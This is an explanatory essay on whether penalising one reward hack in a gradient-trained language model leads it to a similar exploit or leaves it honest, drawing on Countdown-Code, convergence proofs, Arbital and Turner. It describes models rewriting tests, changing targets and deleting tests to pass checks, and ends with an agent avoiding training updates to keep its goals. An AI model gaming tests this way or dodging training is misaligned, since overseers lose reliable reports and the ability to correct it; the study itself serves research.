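# Does penalising one behaviour push a gradient-trained policy to a similar exploit or leave it where it is?

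## What a penalty does to a policy trained by gradients

In reinforcement learning, an AI system attempts a task many times, a program gives each attempt a score called the reward, and training makes the behaviour behind high rewards more likely. The reward rarely captures everything the designers want, so the system can learn to collect it without doing the job. Such a behaviour is an exploit, and using one is reward hacking. Designers often add a penalty, which subtracts reward whenever they detect an exploit they know about. Its effect on exploits they do not know about is harder to predict. Training may move the system to a similar exploit that the penalty misses, or it may leave the system doing the task as intended, without ever finding the other exploit.

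Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a small coding task in which the model receives a few numbers and a target, and has to write an expression that uses each number once and equals the target. The model can edit both the file that holds the problem and the file that holds the test for checking the answer. The reward is 1 if the test passes and 0 if it does not, so the model can earn it by finding a correct expression, rewriting the test so that anything passes (exploit A), or changing the target to a number it can reach (exploit B). Other coding environments allow other exploits, such as deleting tests, special-casing the test inputs and exiting early with a success status (*Coding or Cheating?*, 2026).

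One model in the study, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was trained on example answers, 1.2% of which cheated, and then with reinforcement learning. It then cheated in 85% of its sampled answers. Nearly all of that cheating used exploit A. Exploit B made up 0.04% of it, or roughly one in 3,000 of all sampled answers. A smaller model from the same family, trained without the example answers, cheated in about 60% of its answers and used exploit B each time it cheated.

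Suppose the designers now penalise exploit A and overlook exploit B. Nearly all of the larger model's reward came from exploit A, so it has to change its behaviour to keep scoring well. How its behaviour changes depends on the training rule.

### The gradient for a single choice

A policy is a rule, here a neural network, that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. A rollout is one complete attempt, sampled from the policy and then scored. In a softmax policy, the network produces a number for each action, called its logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so the probabilities sum to one. A language model makes thousands of choices in a rollout, one for each word or piece of a word, but for simplicity this section treats each whole strategy as a single action with its own logit.

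Write π(a) for the probability of behaviour a, r(a) for its reward, and J for the average reward over everything the policy does. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, derive how the policy gradient, the method that most of this literature studies, moves the logit of a. The step is proportional to

π(a) · (r(a) − J)

The factor in brackets is the advantage, the amount by which a behaviour scores above or below the policy's average. Its sign sets the direction in which the behaviour's logit moves, up if the advantage is positive and down if it is negative. The factor π(a) is how often the policy chooses the behaviour, and it scales the speed of the change, so the logit of a behaviour with a large advantage but a tiny probability hardly moves. In tasks with several steps, the change is also proportional to how often the policy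 reaches the situation where the choice arises.

Mei and colleagues built a three-action example for another purpose, but it fits the penalty problem well. In that reading, exploit B earns 1.0, honest solving earns 0.9 because some attempts fail, and exploit A earns 0.1 after the penalty. The policy starts with 94% of its probability on A, 5% on honest solving and 1% on B, so its average reward is 0.149. Exploit B has the larger advantage (0.851 against 0.751), but the policy solves honestly five times as often as it uses B, so the logit for honest solving rises more than four times as fast. In the simulation, the policy moved to the 0.9 action and needed more than 7,000 updates to leave it. When they swapped the two small probabilities, so that the best action started at 5%, the policy was close to the optimum after 100 updates.

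The policy's remaining use of the penalised exploit helps keep it at honest solving. Mei and Osband (2026) call this self-trapping in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*. Once honest solving dominates, occasional attempts at exploit A pull the average reward below 0.9, which gives honest solving a positive advantage. Because nearly all rollouts are honest, the logit for honest solving grows at almost the full rate. With the rewards above, exploit B's logit grows faster only if the policy uses B at least four times as often as A. As exploit A dies out, this effect weakens and B begins to gain.

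All this assumes a separate logit for each behaviour. In a neural network, behaviours share parameters, so an update aimed at one also shifts others. Mei and Osband proved that a modified update escapes such traps quickly when the logits are separate, then constructed a case with shared parameters in which it can stall permanently. The formula shows where the pressure on a language model comes from, but it predicts poorly where the model ends up.

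### Planners and gradient learners

Gradient training adjusts the policy from the rollouts in the current batch, without comparing all the options as a planner would, so a behaviour absent from the batch gets no credit. If exploit B appeared in one answer in 3,000, about one in twelve batches of 256 rollouts would contain it. The nearest unblocked strategy argument, on which a prohibition pushes a system to the most similar option the prohibition fails to cover, is based on a planner that compares all the options it can think of and takes the best. If someone forbids that option, the planner moves to the runner-up at once, even if it has never tried it.

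The gradient can be tiny even when the policy is far from optimal. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) analyses a chain of states with a reward only at the far end and four actions in each state, one of which leads towards it. If the policy gives that action less than a one-in-four chance in every state, the gradient shrinks exponentially with the length of the chain. Algorithms designed to seek out unexplored states solve the same chain with a number of samples that grows only polynomially with its length, so the difficulty comes from the learning rule rather than the task.

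The contrast is less clear when the policy is a language model that reasons before it answers. Training still works by gradients, but the model can plan to some extent within a single rollout, and if it works out what a test fails to check, it may attempt an exploit it has never used. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, found evidence that fits this. They trained a coding model on flawed tests and questioned it at intervals about a fixed set of solutions. Its ability to explain how a wrong solution would pass began to rise sharply around step 103, some 60 steps before cheating became frequent. Suppressing the internal activity tied to this kind of assessment cut the cheating rate by 26 percentage points, but it also increased ordinary failures, so the causal interpretation remains tentative.

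### Stuck, settled or merely slow

A policy that has stopped changing may be at a local optimum, on a plateau or in a compliant basin. At a local optimum, no small change improves the policy, although a better one exists elsewhere. On a plateau, improvement is possible, but the gradient is so small that training barely changes the policy. A compliant basin is a set of policies that lack the penalised behaviour and to which further training keeps returning.

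Path dependence means that the final policy depends on its starting point, the order of training and chance events along the way. The two Qwen models with different exploits are a likely example, although they differed in size as well as in training. Reachability is whether training can get from the current policy to a given behaviour within a given number of samples and updates, so an exploit can be out of reach in 1,000 updates but within reach in 10,000.

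In a finite run, a plateau and a local optimum look the same, with a flat reward curve and a gradient near zero. *Ray Interference* (2019) defines a plateau as a place where learning slows and later speeds up again, so an observer can be sure of one only after it ends. The wait can be exponentially long (*Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, 2021). A small gradient also doesn't show that the policy is good because, as Agarwal and colleagues note, it can mean that the policy seldom visits the states where it could do better.

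Mei and colleagues proved that, for a single choice where each action has its own logit, exact gradient updates eventually reach the best action from any start. Any stall in that setting is therefore a plateau rather than a local maximum, and the policy in the three-action example eventually settles on exploit B. But real runs have noisy gradients, shared parameters and a limited number of updates. *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces* (2025), which studies learning from logged data, shows that when actions share features, the number of true local maxima can grow exponentially with the number of actions.

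*Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues, 2018) introduces a test to distinguish a local maximum from a flat region. The test nudges the policy's parameters forwards and backwards in many random directions and measures the reward each time. If every nudge lowers the reward, the policy is at a local maximum; if none changes it, the region is flat. The paper applies the test to a 5×5 grid with a good reward in one corner and a lesser one in another, computing the gradient exactly to remove sampling noise. About a quarter of random initialisations still ended at the lesser reward. Around that solution the gradient was negligible and the curvature slightly negative in every sampled direction, so it looked like both a maximum and a flat region. The convergence proofs don't resolve this, because they require training to start in every state with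 some probability, and this agent always started in the same corner. The test is also less reliable for language models, which have billions of parameters. Ahmed and colleagues used models with hundreds, and warn that random nudges miss directions in larger ones.

Updates that are too large can also flatten a learning curve. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (2026) traces some plateaus in PPO, a widely used policy gradient method, to such updates, which make the policy bounce around a local optimum. Smaller updates help in that case, but they would not help a policy that never samples exploit B.

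### Four outcomes, and how to tell them apart

After a penalty on exploit A, the policy can move to another exploit (substitution), do the task honestly (compliance), keep using exploit A (persistence) or end up neither cheating nor solving the task (collapse).

Beigi and colleagues found clear substitution in tests with three known exploits. When the model was cheating in about 40% of rollouts, they closed two of the three and continued training. Sixty steps later, the model was using the remaining exploit in 49% to 61% of rollouts, depending on which one they had left open. They closed exploits rather than subtracting reward for them. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes these as repairing an environment and revising a reward, but both lower r(A) in the gradient formula. A more important qualification is that the model had already trained for about 180 steps with all three exploits open,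 so the remaining one may not have been rare.

When Khalifa and colleagues subtracted 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward of 1 for any cheating answer, cheating fell below 20%, and the share of problems that the model really solved kept rising. But their detector flagged any tampering with either file, so the penalty covered both exploit A and exploit B. This result therefore cannot show what a policy does when the penalty leaves one of them out.

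The same set-up shows how cheating can persist despite a penalty. Under the smallest penalty, a cheating answer still received a reward of 0.75, while a failed honest attempt received zero. By the formula, the logit for cheating keeps rising as long as the average reward stays below 0.75. Larger penalties suppressed cheating better. An exploit can also persist unnoticed. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes up to 100 rounds of training in simulated settings where patches closed loopholes as they appeared. Many patches targeted the visible form of an exploit, and later outputs often used the same mechanism in a different form.

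The nearest example of collapse comes from an instruction rather than a penalty. When Khalifa and colleagues changed the prompt to strictly prohibit tampering, cheating dropped quickly and the share of problems solved fell to zero.

| Outcome | Penalised exploit | Other exploits | Training reward | Tasks really solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Falls | Rise | Recovers | Few |
| Compliance | Falls | Stay rare | Recovers as solving improves | More |
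| Persistence | Continues, openly or in disguise | Little change | Lower by the penalty, unless the detector misses it | Few |
| Collapse | Falls | Stay rare | Falls | Few or none |

No single measure identifies which of the four outcomes occurred. Training reward recovers under both substitution and compliance, and the rate of the penalised exploit falls under three of the four. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore advises logging real task metrics separately from the training reward. This is easy in Countdown-Code, where checking a sum is trivial, but for most software tasks a trustworthy check of the true result takes a lot of work. Each exploit also needs its own count. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against pooling different mechanisms into one rate, and asks for the number of independent runs, the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit, and whether the behaviour persists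 once the loophole is closed.

The table doesn't show whether compliance will last. To judge that, an observer would want to know how often the policy still attempts exploit B and whether runs with different random seeds end with the same behaviour. Measuring how often a rare behaviour occurs takes many thousands of samples. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a study of coding models trained with two open exploits, used four or five runs per condition and a control group trained on a patched version of the task. Four or five runs are enough to reveal large differences between runs, but could easily miss an outcome that occurs in one run out of twenty.

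Restoring the old reward is a more direct test. Beigi and colleagues switched their cheating model to a reward based on complete tests, and its cheating rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. After 80 steps they restored the old reward, which used flawed tests. Cheating became frequent again in 22 steps, compared with 164 for the original model.

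## The case that training will find the next exploit

The nearest unblocked strategy argument is about penalties in general, whatever the training method. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, a page on a reference site about AI alignment, describes a system that ranks behaviour X highest by its own criterion. People dislike X and add a penalty that they think covers everything bad about it. The system may then choose the behaviour most similar to X that doesn't trigger the penalty.

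The page's main example is an imaginary AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it organises files, tells jokes and helps people take out the rubbish. With more computing power it starts planning to give people heroin, so the programmers subtract 100 points for that. It switches to cocaine, they penalise a list of drugs, and it considers inventing one that is not on the list. After further penalties it plans to have a separate machine give people heroin, then to pay humans to do it, then to advertise the drug. After a penalty on persuasion it goes back to helping with the rubbish and seems safe, but by the time it thinks of altering brains to produce their own opiates, the programmers can no longer change its goal.

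The AI in this story grows more capable between patches, and the new exploits are options it could not think of before. A patch can therefore hold as long as the AI's abilities stay the same. This makes the argument hard to test with a single training run, because if a model complies after a penalty, a defender of the argument can reply that the model has not yet thought of the next exploit. That reply is reasonable for a model that is still improving, but weaker for one that already uses exploit B once in 3,000 answers, since it has plainly found B.

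Arbital lists three preconditions. First, the system chooses actions by their consequences, or runs "some other search" that may find a similar behaviour when X is blocked. Second, the domain is rich, so nobody can be sure of having described everything that resembles X. Noughts and crosses is not rich, because anyone can check that no other square works almost like the centre. Third, the system lacks an exact definition of what its designers value. A chess program has an exact definition of winning, so its programmers don't need to keep patching it. Most coding tasks meet the second and third conditions.

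The words "some other search" extend the argument beyond planners. Arbital's example is an imagined early, weak chess program that keeps throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board for strange reasons. If its programmers forbid that, it may throw the queen onto the left edge for the same reasons. The ban removes one bad move but leaves its cause in place, so the program can make a similar mistake without looking for a loophole. Similarly, a gradient-trained model that has learned to treat the test file as something it may edit could keep that habit after training penalises one kind of edit. But whether a similar mistake follows depends on what caused the first one, which the example doesn't specify.

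In the comments, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, largely agreed with the argument but took it as a reason to avoid the whole approach. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build a system to maximise a stated goal minus some ad hoc exceptions, because the design seemed bound to fail. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, suggested that they might disagree about whether advanced systems will maximise anything over a rich space of options. Yudkowsky expected them to. Developers now train models on a reward minus a penalty, but the resulting policy need not itself maximise that quantity.

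### Learning the rule behind the patches

Stuart Armstrong, who also works on AI alignment, explains why the next exploit is likely to resemble the banned one. The system tried the banned behaviour because it scored well, so similar behaviours will probably score well too. In his example, a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase while rushing through its job. Its owner forbids it to break white vases, but it then breaks a blue one and later a red one, and the owner adds a new ban each time.

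Armstrong proposes giving the robot the patches as examples and having it learn the rule they share, that it shouldn't break vases. He points out that even the first patch involves some learning, because the robot has to recognise a white vase in any room and any light. He leaves open whether examples can convey enough of what people want, and whether the system might learn to manipulate people instead.

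Arbital argues that a list of examples is unlikely to pin down everything people mean by a bad outcome. "Poisonous" is a single word to a person, but the set of poisonous molecules has a very complicated boundary. The page therefore favours allowing approved strategies over banning bad ones. However, a rule such as "Do not alter the files used for grading" is much simpler than a full account of human values, and it would cover both exploits in Countdown-Code. A neural network also has to generalise a penalty to some extent, since it will rarely meet exactly the same rollout again, but this generalisation may or may not reach exploit B.

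### Eurisko and the fleet tournaments

A similar cycle of patches and new exploits took place in the early 1980s. Lenat (1983), in *Nature of Heuristics III*, describes using his program Eurisko to design fleets on a budget of a trillion credits for a wargame with more than a hundred pages of rules. Eurisko started from a fleet of twenty large ships, altered their number, size, armour and weapons, and tested the results in simulated battles. It drew design rules from the winners to guide later changes.

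The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. It also had a tiny ship so agile that normal ships could not hit it. If the fleet was losing, that ship could hold the front line while the others withdrew for repairs and then restarted the battle. The fleet won the 1981 national tournament.

The organisers then began changing the rules. In *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, Housman (1982) proposed abolishing repairs, limiting the supply of missiles and ensuring that every ship could be hit. He also wanted to stop designers fitting single weapons just to absorb damage, a trick that Eurisko's ships used. Human players had also looked for gaps, and Housman proposed a clearer ban on robot pilots because many players were using them to get around a limit on pilots.

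Lenat reports that the changes introduced more loopholes than they removed. One new loophole involved a ship that sank itself when damaged so that it would not reduce the fleet's agility. Eurisko's new fleet won the 1982 tournament.

This case is better evidence that a search will replace a blocked exploit than that the replacement will be the nearest one. Most of the ships in the 1982 fleet were very fast and had no armour, the reverse of the year before. However, both fleets lacked large weapons, and Eurisko reused a general rule that nearly extreme designs tend to win. Conventional fleets, the closest thing to honest play in this contest, kept losing to unusual ones, so returning to them would not have improved Eurisko's results.

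Eurisko's search also differed from gradient training. When several designs beat one another in a circle, it treated this as a kind of local maximum and tried a very different fleet, a jump that policy gradients do not make. Lenat also helped by reviewing the results after about every twelve hours of machine time and removing rules he considered invalid. He credited himself with 60% of the win and Eurisko with 40%. *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* includes the view that even 40% probably overstates the program's share.

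### What policy gradients reach in the limit

Convergence theory gives an argument that applies directly to gradient-trained policies. A penalty changes the reward and leaves the training rule as it was. If r(a) is the old reward for behaviour a, D(a) the chance that the detector flags it and c the size of the penalty, the new average reward for a is

r′(a) = r(a) − c · D(a)

According to the convergence-limit argument, if policy gradients reach the best policy for every reward, they also reach the best one for r′. If an exploit that the penalty misses earns the most under r′, that policy uses it. The policy's history doesn't affect this result, because the guarantee holds for any starting probabilities above zero.

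Agarwal and colleagues proved the convergence result for softmax policies in problems with finitely many states and actions. They assume a separate logit for every action in every state (the tabular case), exact gradients, a small enough step size and some chance of starting in each state. The expected reward from every state then approaches its maximum as the number of updates goes to infinity.

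The proof first shows that no update lowers the value of any state, so the values must converge. It then assumes that some action would still do better than its state's final value. Since the gradient shrinks to zero, that action's probability must too. But the action has a positive advantage, so its logit keeps rising, however slowly, and the proof derives a contradiction from how the logits move.

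In *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*, Bhandari and Russo (2019) prove that in a finite problem where the policy can assign any probabilities to actions, every stationary point (a policy at which the gradient gives no direction of improvement) is globally optimal. The result also assumes exact gradients and a starting distribution that covers the states the best policy visits. Under those conditions, a compliant policy cannot be a local optimum if an exploit earns more reward.

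The guarantee is weaker in practice for a softmax policy, which adjusts its probabilities only through logits. Bhandari and Russo warn that when one action has nearly all the probability, changing the logits hardly changes the policy. A policy that uses exploit A in 99.99% of rollouts is already in this position when the penalty begins. Its average reward falls along with the reward for A, so A's advantage stays close to zero and the penalty does little to move the policy in any direction.

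Natural policy gradient, a variant that corrects for how strongly the logits affect the probabilities, largely removes this obstacle in the tabular case. Agarwal and colleagues show that each logit then moves in proportion to its advantage, without the factor π(a). In the three-action example, exploit B's logit rises faster than honest solving's from the first update. With a step size of 1, B closes the fivefold probability gap in about 16 updates. But this calculation assumes exact advantages, and a real run that has never sampled B has no direct estimate of B's advantage.

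Designers can also add a term to the objective that keeps action probabilities from getting too small. Agarwal and colleagues analyse one such term, a log barrier, whose penalty grows without bound as any probability approaches zero. Once training with this term has nearly converged, every action with a positive advantage has at least half the probability it would have if the policy chose uniformly at random, so a high-scoring exploit could not remain extremely rare. The more common entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability across actions, penalises small probabilities much less, and their analysis gives no such guarantee for it.

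### Which assumptions fail for large networks

Real runs estimate gradients from a batch of rollouts. Agarwal and colleagues note that in the chain of states with a reward at the far end, estimates from random exploration will typically be zero. Bhandari and Russo point to classical results in which most noisy methods reach the same limit as exact ones, provided the step sizes shrink suitably and some regularity conditions hold, so noise alone doesn't defeat the convergence-limit argument. The larger problem for the argument is that real runs stop long before the limit.

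The assumption about starting states fails in most coding tasks. For example, the theorem requires training to start some of the time from the state where the model has just opened the test file, but an ordinary rollout starts at the prompt and reaches that state only if the model chooses to open the file. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether gradient training still converges to the optimum without this condition. In the grid experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, some runs ended at the lesser reward despite exact gradients, which is a reason to doubt that it does.

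Language models also cannot have a separate parameter for each choice, so they share parameters across all of them. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces, there are ten billion possible two-piece openings, and a table would need a separate set of logits for the piece that follows each one.

Bhandari and Russo show how sharing a parameter between states can leave training stuck, using a problem with two states, left and right. The penalty for each step is 1 for staying left, 0 for staying right and 2 for crossing in either direction. If future penalties matter enough, the best policy moves right and stays there. Suppose the policy has one parameter, the probability of choosing right in either state. If this probability is low, a policy that moves right will almost certainly move back on the next step. The round trip incurs a total penalty of 4, compared with 2 for staying left for two steps.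 The gradient therefore lowers the probability of choosing right until it reaches zero, where no small change helps.

The best policy, with the parameter set to 1, was available throughout. For the same reason, training could fail to find an exploit or an honest solution that pays off only after several coordinated steps.

Some parameter sharing is compatible with the guarantee. Bhandari and Russo require the set of available policies to be closed under policy improvement. For any policy in the set, the set must also contain the policy that makes the best choice in every state, assuming the old policy is followed afterwards. The single-step problem of finding that improvement must also have no suboptimal stationary points. If the set is only approximately closed, they can still bound how far a stationary point falls short of the optimum. A very large network might come close to meeting these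 conditions, but this would be hard to verify for a language model.

### When honest work is the best option left

Even where every assumption holds, the theorem predicts cheating only if cheating pays more. Suppose that an honest attempt earns 1 with probability p and nothing otherwise, while exploit B passes with probability q and the detector catches it with probability d. Honest work is the better option when

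p > q − c · d

With p = 0.9, an exploit that always passes and that the detector always misses earns more reward on average than honest work. If it passes only 85% of the time, honest work earns more, and the theorem predicts compliance. The theorem also predicts compliance if the exploit always passes but the detector catches it in a quarter of attempts and the penalty is 0.75, because the exploit's average reward is then about 0.81.

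The tabular theorem gives even less support to substitution if each problem counts as a separate state. For any problem with a correct answer, a policy that always writes that answer earns the full reward of 1, the same as a perfect exploit. The theorem guarantees what reward training approaches, but not which of several equally rewarded policies it reaches. Exploit B therefore has a strict advantage only on problems where no honest answer can pass.

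In practice a model cannot solve every solvable problem, and an exploit earns more reward than an honest attempt on the ones it fails. The convergence-limit argument therefore holds only if honest work remains harder than cheating. As a model gets better at a fixed set of tasks, it has less to gain from exploits. In Arbital's story, however, a more capable model finds new ones. Which effect is larger depends on the tasks and on the weaknesses in the tests.

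### Searching within a single attempt

A policy that has learned to plan could find exploit B even if its training doesn't meet the conditions of the convergence theorems. Gradient training searches through parameters, where a flat region or a local optimum can separate one strategy from another. A policy that plans can also search within a single episode, by predicting the results of several ways to pass a test and choosing one. If exploit A stops earning reward, the policy might switch to B with little or no change to its parameters.

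Such planning would also help gradient training find exploit B. If it raised the rate of B from one in 3,000 rollouts to one in ten, a batch of 256 would contain about 26 examples. Training could then reinforce B directly, and the model would need less planning to find it later.

This route assumes that the model is trying to pass the test and has not merely learned a habit of making certain edits. The model also has to know that A is now penalised. Unless designers state the penalty in the prompt, it affects the model only through parameter updates after a rollout, and those updates might make A less likely without giving the model any reason to look for a substitute. Finally, the model has to predict that B will pass. Well before it cheated often, Beigi and colleagues' model became better at explaining how wrong solutions could pass. This suggests that training can produce the ability,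 but does not show that a model would use it to replace a penalised exploit.

Planning could also make compliance more reliable. If the penalty teaches the model to avoid tampering in general, as Armstrong hoped patches might, the model can recognise exploit B as tampering and reject it without ever having tried it. If the model learns only to avoid whatever the detector flags, planning can instead lead it to B.

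## The case that a penalised policy stays where training left it

The opposing view is based on how each training update changes the policy, not on which policy would earn the most reward. Training rewards only behaviour the policy tries, so a policy that gives up exploit A, solves problems honestly and never tries exploit B may stay honest even though B would earn more reward.

### Reward as a builder of habits

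In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that reward "chisels cognitive grooves" into an agent rather than becoming the agent's goal. In one of his examples, a person trains an agent by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The network is processing the rubbish and the bin at the time, so the update strengthens tendencies such as grabbing rubbish when it comes into view. Even if the agent later works out that the button causes these updates, it has no tendency to press the button itself, because training has never rewarded that.

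Turner's essay originally claimed that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. In November 2022, Turner withdrew this as untrue of policy gradients in general and claimed instead that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. In a 2023 note, Turner limited the essay to model-free policy gradient methods such as PPO, which improve a policy from sampled rewards without planning through a learned model of the environment.

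The essay also rejects the convergence-limit argument. Turner illustrates that argument with value iteration, an algorithm that keeps a table of how good each state is and repeatedly passes value from each state to its neighbours. If a drug on the other side of the world carries a huge reward, its value eventually spreads back to the agent's current state, and the agent sets off to take it. Turner replies that real learners don't work this way, because one that tried every action would soon kill itself. That reason is weak for coding tasks, where a model in an isolated test environment can try any edit safely. For those tasks, the limited number of rollouts is the better reason to doubt that training will find exploit B.

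Another argument for reward-seeking is that training selects policies for high reward. Turner answers that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours seeking red objects as much as seeking reward. Similarly, a model that earned its reward through exploit A might have learned to rewrite the test file, to make the test pass by any means, or to seek reward. These tendencies produce the same behaviour until designers penalise A. A model that had only learned to rewrite the file would then have no particular reason to try B, but a model with either of the other tendencies might.

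On this view, a penalty can have gaps and still work. Turner argues in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* that a loss function, the score that training tries to lower, only has to produce good habits and need not capture everything the designers want. If those habits settle before the policy finds a gap in the penalty, it may never look for one, whereas Arbital expects the system to find the gap eventually.

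However, Turner was asking whether agents come to value the reward signal itself, not whether they switch exploits. A later post, *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, makes this distinction explicit by classing nearly all observed reward hacking as finding unintended solutions to the task, which the 2022 essay was not about. The essay describes a mechanism that could keep a penalised model honest for as long as it doesn't sample exploit B, but doesn't predict that the model will stay honest. Turner accepts that a chance discovery could end this, and advises keeping the reward button away from an agent until it can foresee what pressing the button would do to it.

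### High and low path dependence

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, is about how much the details of training affect the final model in general. Under high path dependence, the circuits (parts of the network that carry out particular computations) that form early survive to the end, and different runs form different ones. Inspecting the model halfway through training would then reveal a lot about the final model. Under low path dependence, similar runs produce much the same final model, and late training often replaces early circuits with better ones.

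The post suggests mechanisms both for staying put and for moving to a similar exploit. Features learned early can remove the gradient that would have built an alternative, and some abilities are hard to reach because they need several parts that are useless on their own. But a network with very many parameters may have plenty of routes between solutions that look quite different.

In one of the post's hypothetical cases, which closely resembles a compliant basin, models fall early into one of two clusters. Further training reverses a slight nudge to a model's parameters towards the other cluster, but a hard enough push moves the model there permanently. If penalties work like this, a weak one would have only a temporary effect, and a strong one would produce lasting compliance. The post also describes corrections made midway through training that amount to "shallow patches", which later training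 erases.

High path dependence makes it harder for developers to copy a successful penalty, because small differences between two laboratories' training procedures could lead to different behaviour even if both use the same reward. The post mostly takes no position on which picture is right. It groups these properties together on the unproven hypothesis that they are correlated.

### Runs that agree in training and differ elsewhere

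The post reports no experiments, but its commenters and an earlier talk by Evan Hubinger, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, cite several. In one, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of the language model BERT on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the random starting values of their final layer and the random batching of examples.

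Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new questions like those it was trained on. The researchers then tested the copies on pairs of sentences with subject and object swapped, where a model has to recognise that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Some copies had learned to use grammar, while others relied on which words the sentences shared.

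Later work tested whether these copies occupied separate basins. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites a finding by Juneja and colleagues that sorting the copies by accuracy on such sentences gives nearly the same two groups as sorting them by mode connectivity. Two networks are mode-connected if a path between their parameters keeps the training error low. Moving from one strategy to the other would therefore mean performing worse along the way.

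This supports the idea of stable basins, but the comparison with a penalty is imperfect. Both strategies did equally well on the training data, so training favoured neither. Under a penalty, exploit B still earns more than honest work on problems the model often fails, so sampling it there pushes the policy away from compliance.

A commenter on *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* trained a small network on toy data with an L1 regulariser, which penalises large parameters, and removed it after about 100 steps. The network settled on a way of separating the data that persisted for at least 5,000 more steps. This informal demonstration penalised parameters rather than behaviour, but it shows that a brief penalty can have a lasting effect.

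Another commenter objected that this should not count as path dependence if almost all ordinary runs end alike. The dispute is partly about the word, but it matters when testing a penalty because agreement between runs with different seeds doesn't show that the effect of a deliberate intervention would wear off.

Evidence for low path dependence comes mostly from supervised learning, in which a network learns from a fixed set of examples. Hubinger points to grokking, in which a network trained on arithmetic performs poorly on new problems for a long time and then converges on an exact method. He also cites Mingard and colleagues, who compared how often gradient descent finds a given solution with how often it turns up when researchers draw parameters at random and keep those that perform well. The probabilities were similar, which suggests that the route training takes matters little. Hubinger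 leaned slightly towards low path dependence overall.

In the comments, the researcher Neel Nanda mentioned induction heads, circuits that help a language model continue patterns from earlier in a text. They form at around the same point in training across a range of model sizes. More recently, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, reported a similar regularity in behaviour. The answer can also depend on what researchers measure. *Same features, different encodings* found that networks that learned three simple tasks steadily had the same features as networks that learned them by grokking, but encoded those features differently.

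Robert Kirk, another commenter, doubted that one answer could cover all of machine learning, and Hubinger agreed that path dependence probably varies between training processes. Both cited reinforcement learning as highly path-dependent, since the same set-up often succeeds with one random seed and fails with another. But such failures can also come from poor exploration or unstable updates, so they don't show that a successful policy would be stable.

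### When the policy writes its own training data

A commenter on the path dependence post expects the path dependence that matters most for safety to arise where a model's behaviour influences its own training data. This happens by default in reinforcement learning but not in ordinary pretraining, where the text to predict is the same whatever the model does.

The formulas for a single choice show how large the difference can be. Suppose a softmax model learns by imitating a fixed set of examples, and q(a) is the share of examples that show behaviour a. The average push on that behaviour's logit is proportional to

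q(a) − π(a)

If the model's probability π(a) for an action a falls below the action's share q(a) in the data, imitation pushes the action's logit up, and this push approaches q(a) as π(a) approaches zero. Imitation therefore keeps restoring a behaviour that appears in the examples. In a policy gradient, the push is π(a) · (r(a) − J), where r(a) is the action's reward and J is the policy's expected reward, so it shrinks to zero as π(a) does.

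Suppose exploit B falls to one in 300,000 rollouts and has an advantage of 0.1. The expected policy gradient on its logit is then one three-millionth. If the model were instead trained to imitate a fixed set of examples, and B made up one in 3,000 of them, the upward push would be about a thousand times stronger. Imitation would restore B even if it earned nothing, but reinforcement learning can let B fade despite its above-average reward. A model that has stopped opening the test file also produces no rollouts that show what it could change there.

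Another LessWrong commenter reaches the same conclusion and adds that supervised learning has exact gradients and can nearly always find a direction out of a basin. The commenter is less sure about reinforcement learning, where updates affect the data the policy later trains on and so might create stable end points. This feedback is limited because designers choose the tasks and the reward, and new problems can lead a policy into situations it had stopped visiting.

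### Predictions for a penalty

If this view is right, a policy penalised for exploit A will keep complying as long as it never samples exploit B, and near-identical runs can end differently. Suppose the probability of sampling B stays at one in 300,000 per rollout, and training runs for 1,000 updates of 256 rollouts each. About 43% of runs would never sample B. One sample would rarely be enough to make B common, so fewer than 57% of runs would end up using it. Which runs ended up using B would depend largely on the seed.

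An experimenter could test this by adding a few rewarded examples of exploit B to a compliant policy's training batches. If B then spread, the policy had stayed compliant because it lacked samples of B. If B remained rare, the penalty had probably taught the network something more general, such as not to touch the grading files.

Past training can also make an exploit easier to recover. When Beigi and colleagues restored their flawed tests after a period of honest reward, cheating returned much faster than it had first developed. Lasting compliance is therefore more plausible for a model that has never used B much than for one that used it often before the penalty.

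### Models that work out what earns reward

A commenter on Turner's essay objected that a policy with a good understanding of the world would get more reward by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should select such policies over time. The commenter didn't think this required exploration, because rewards are imperfect and the intended behaviour sometimes gets less reward than it should.

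Turner replied with a thought experiment about an agent that has learned to collect raspberries, each worth a reward of 1. The agent faces a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. It foresees that eating the blueberry would cause an update that makes it seek blueberries and collect fewer raspberries. It therefore stays out of the maze, and the update never happens.

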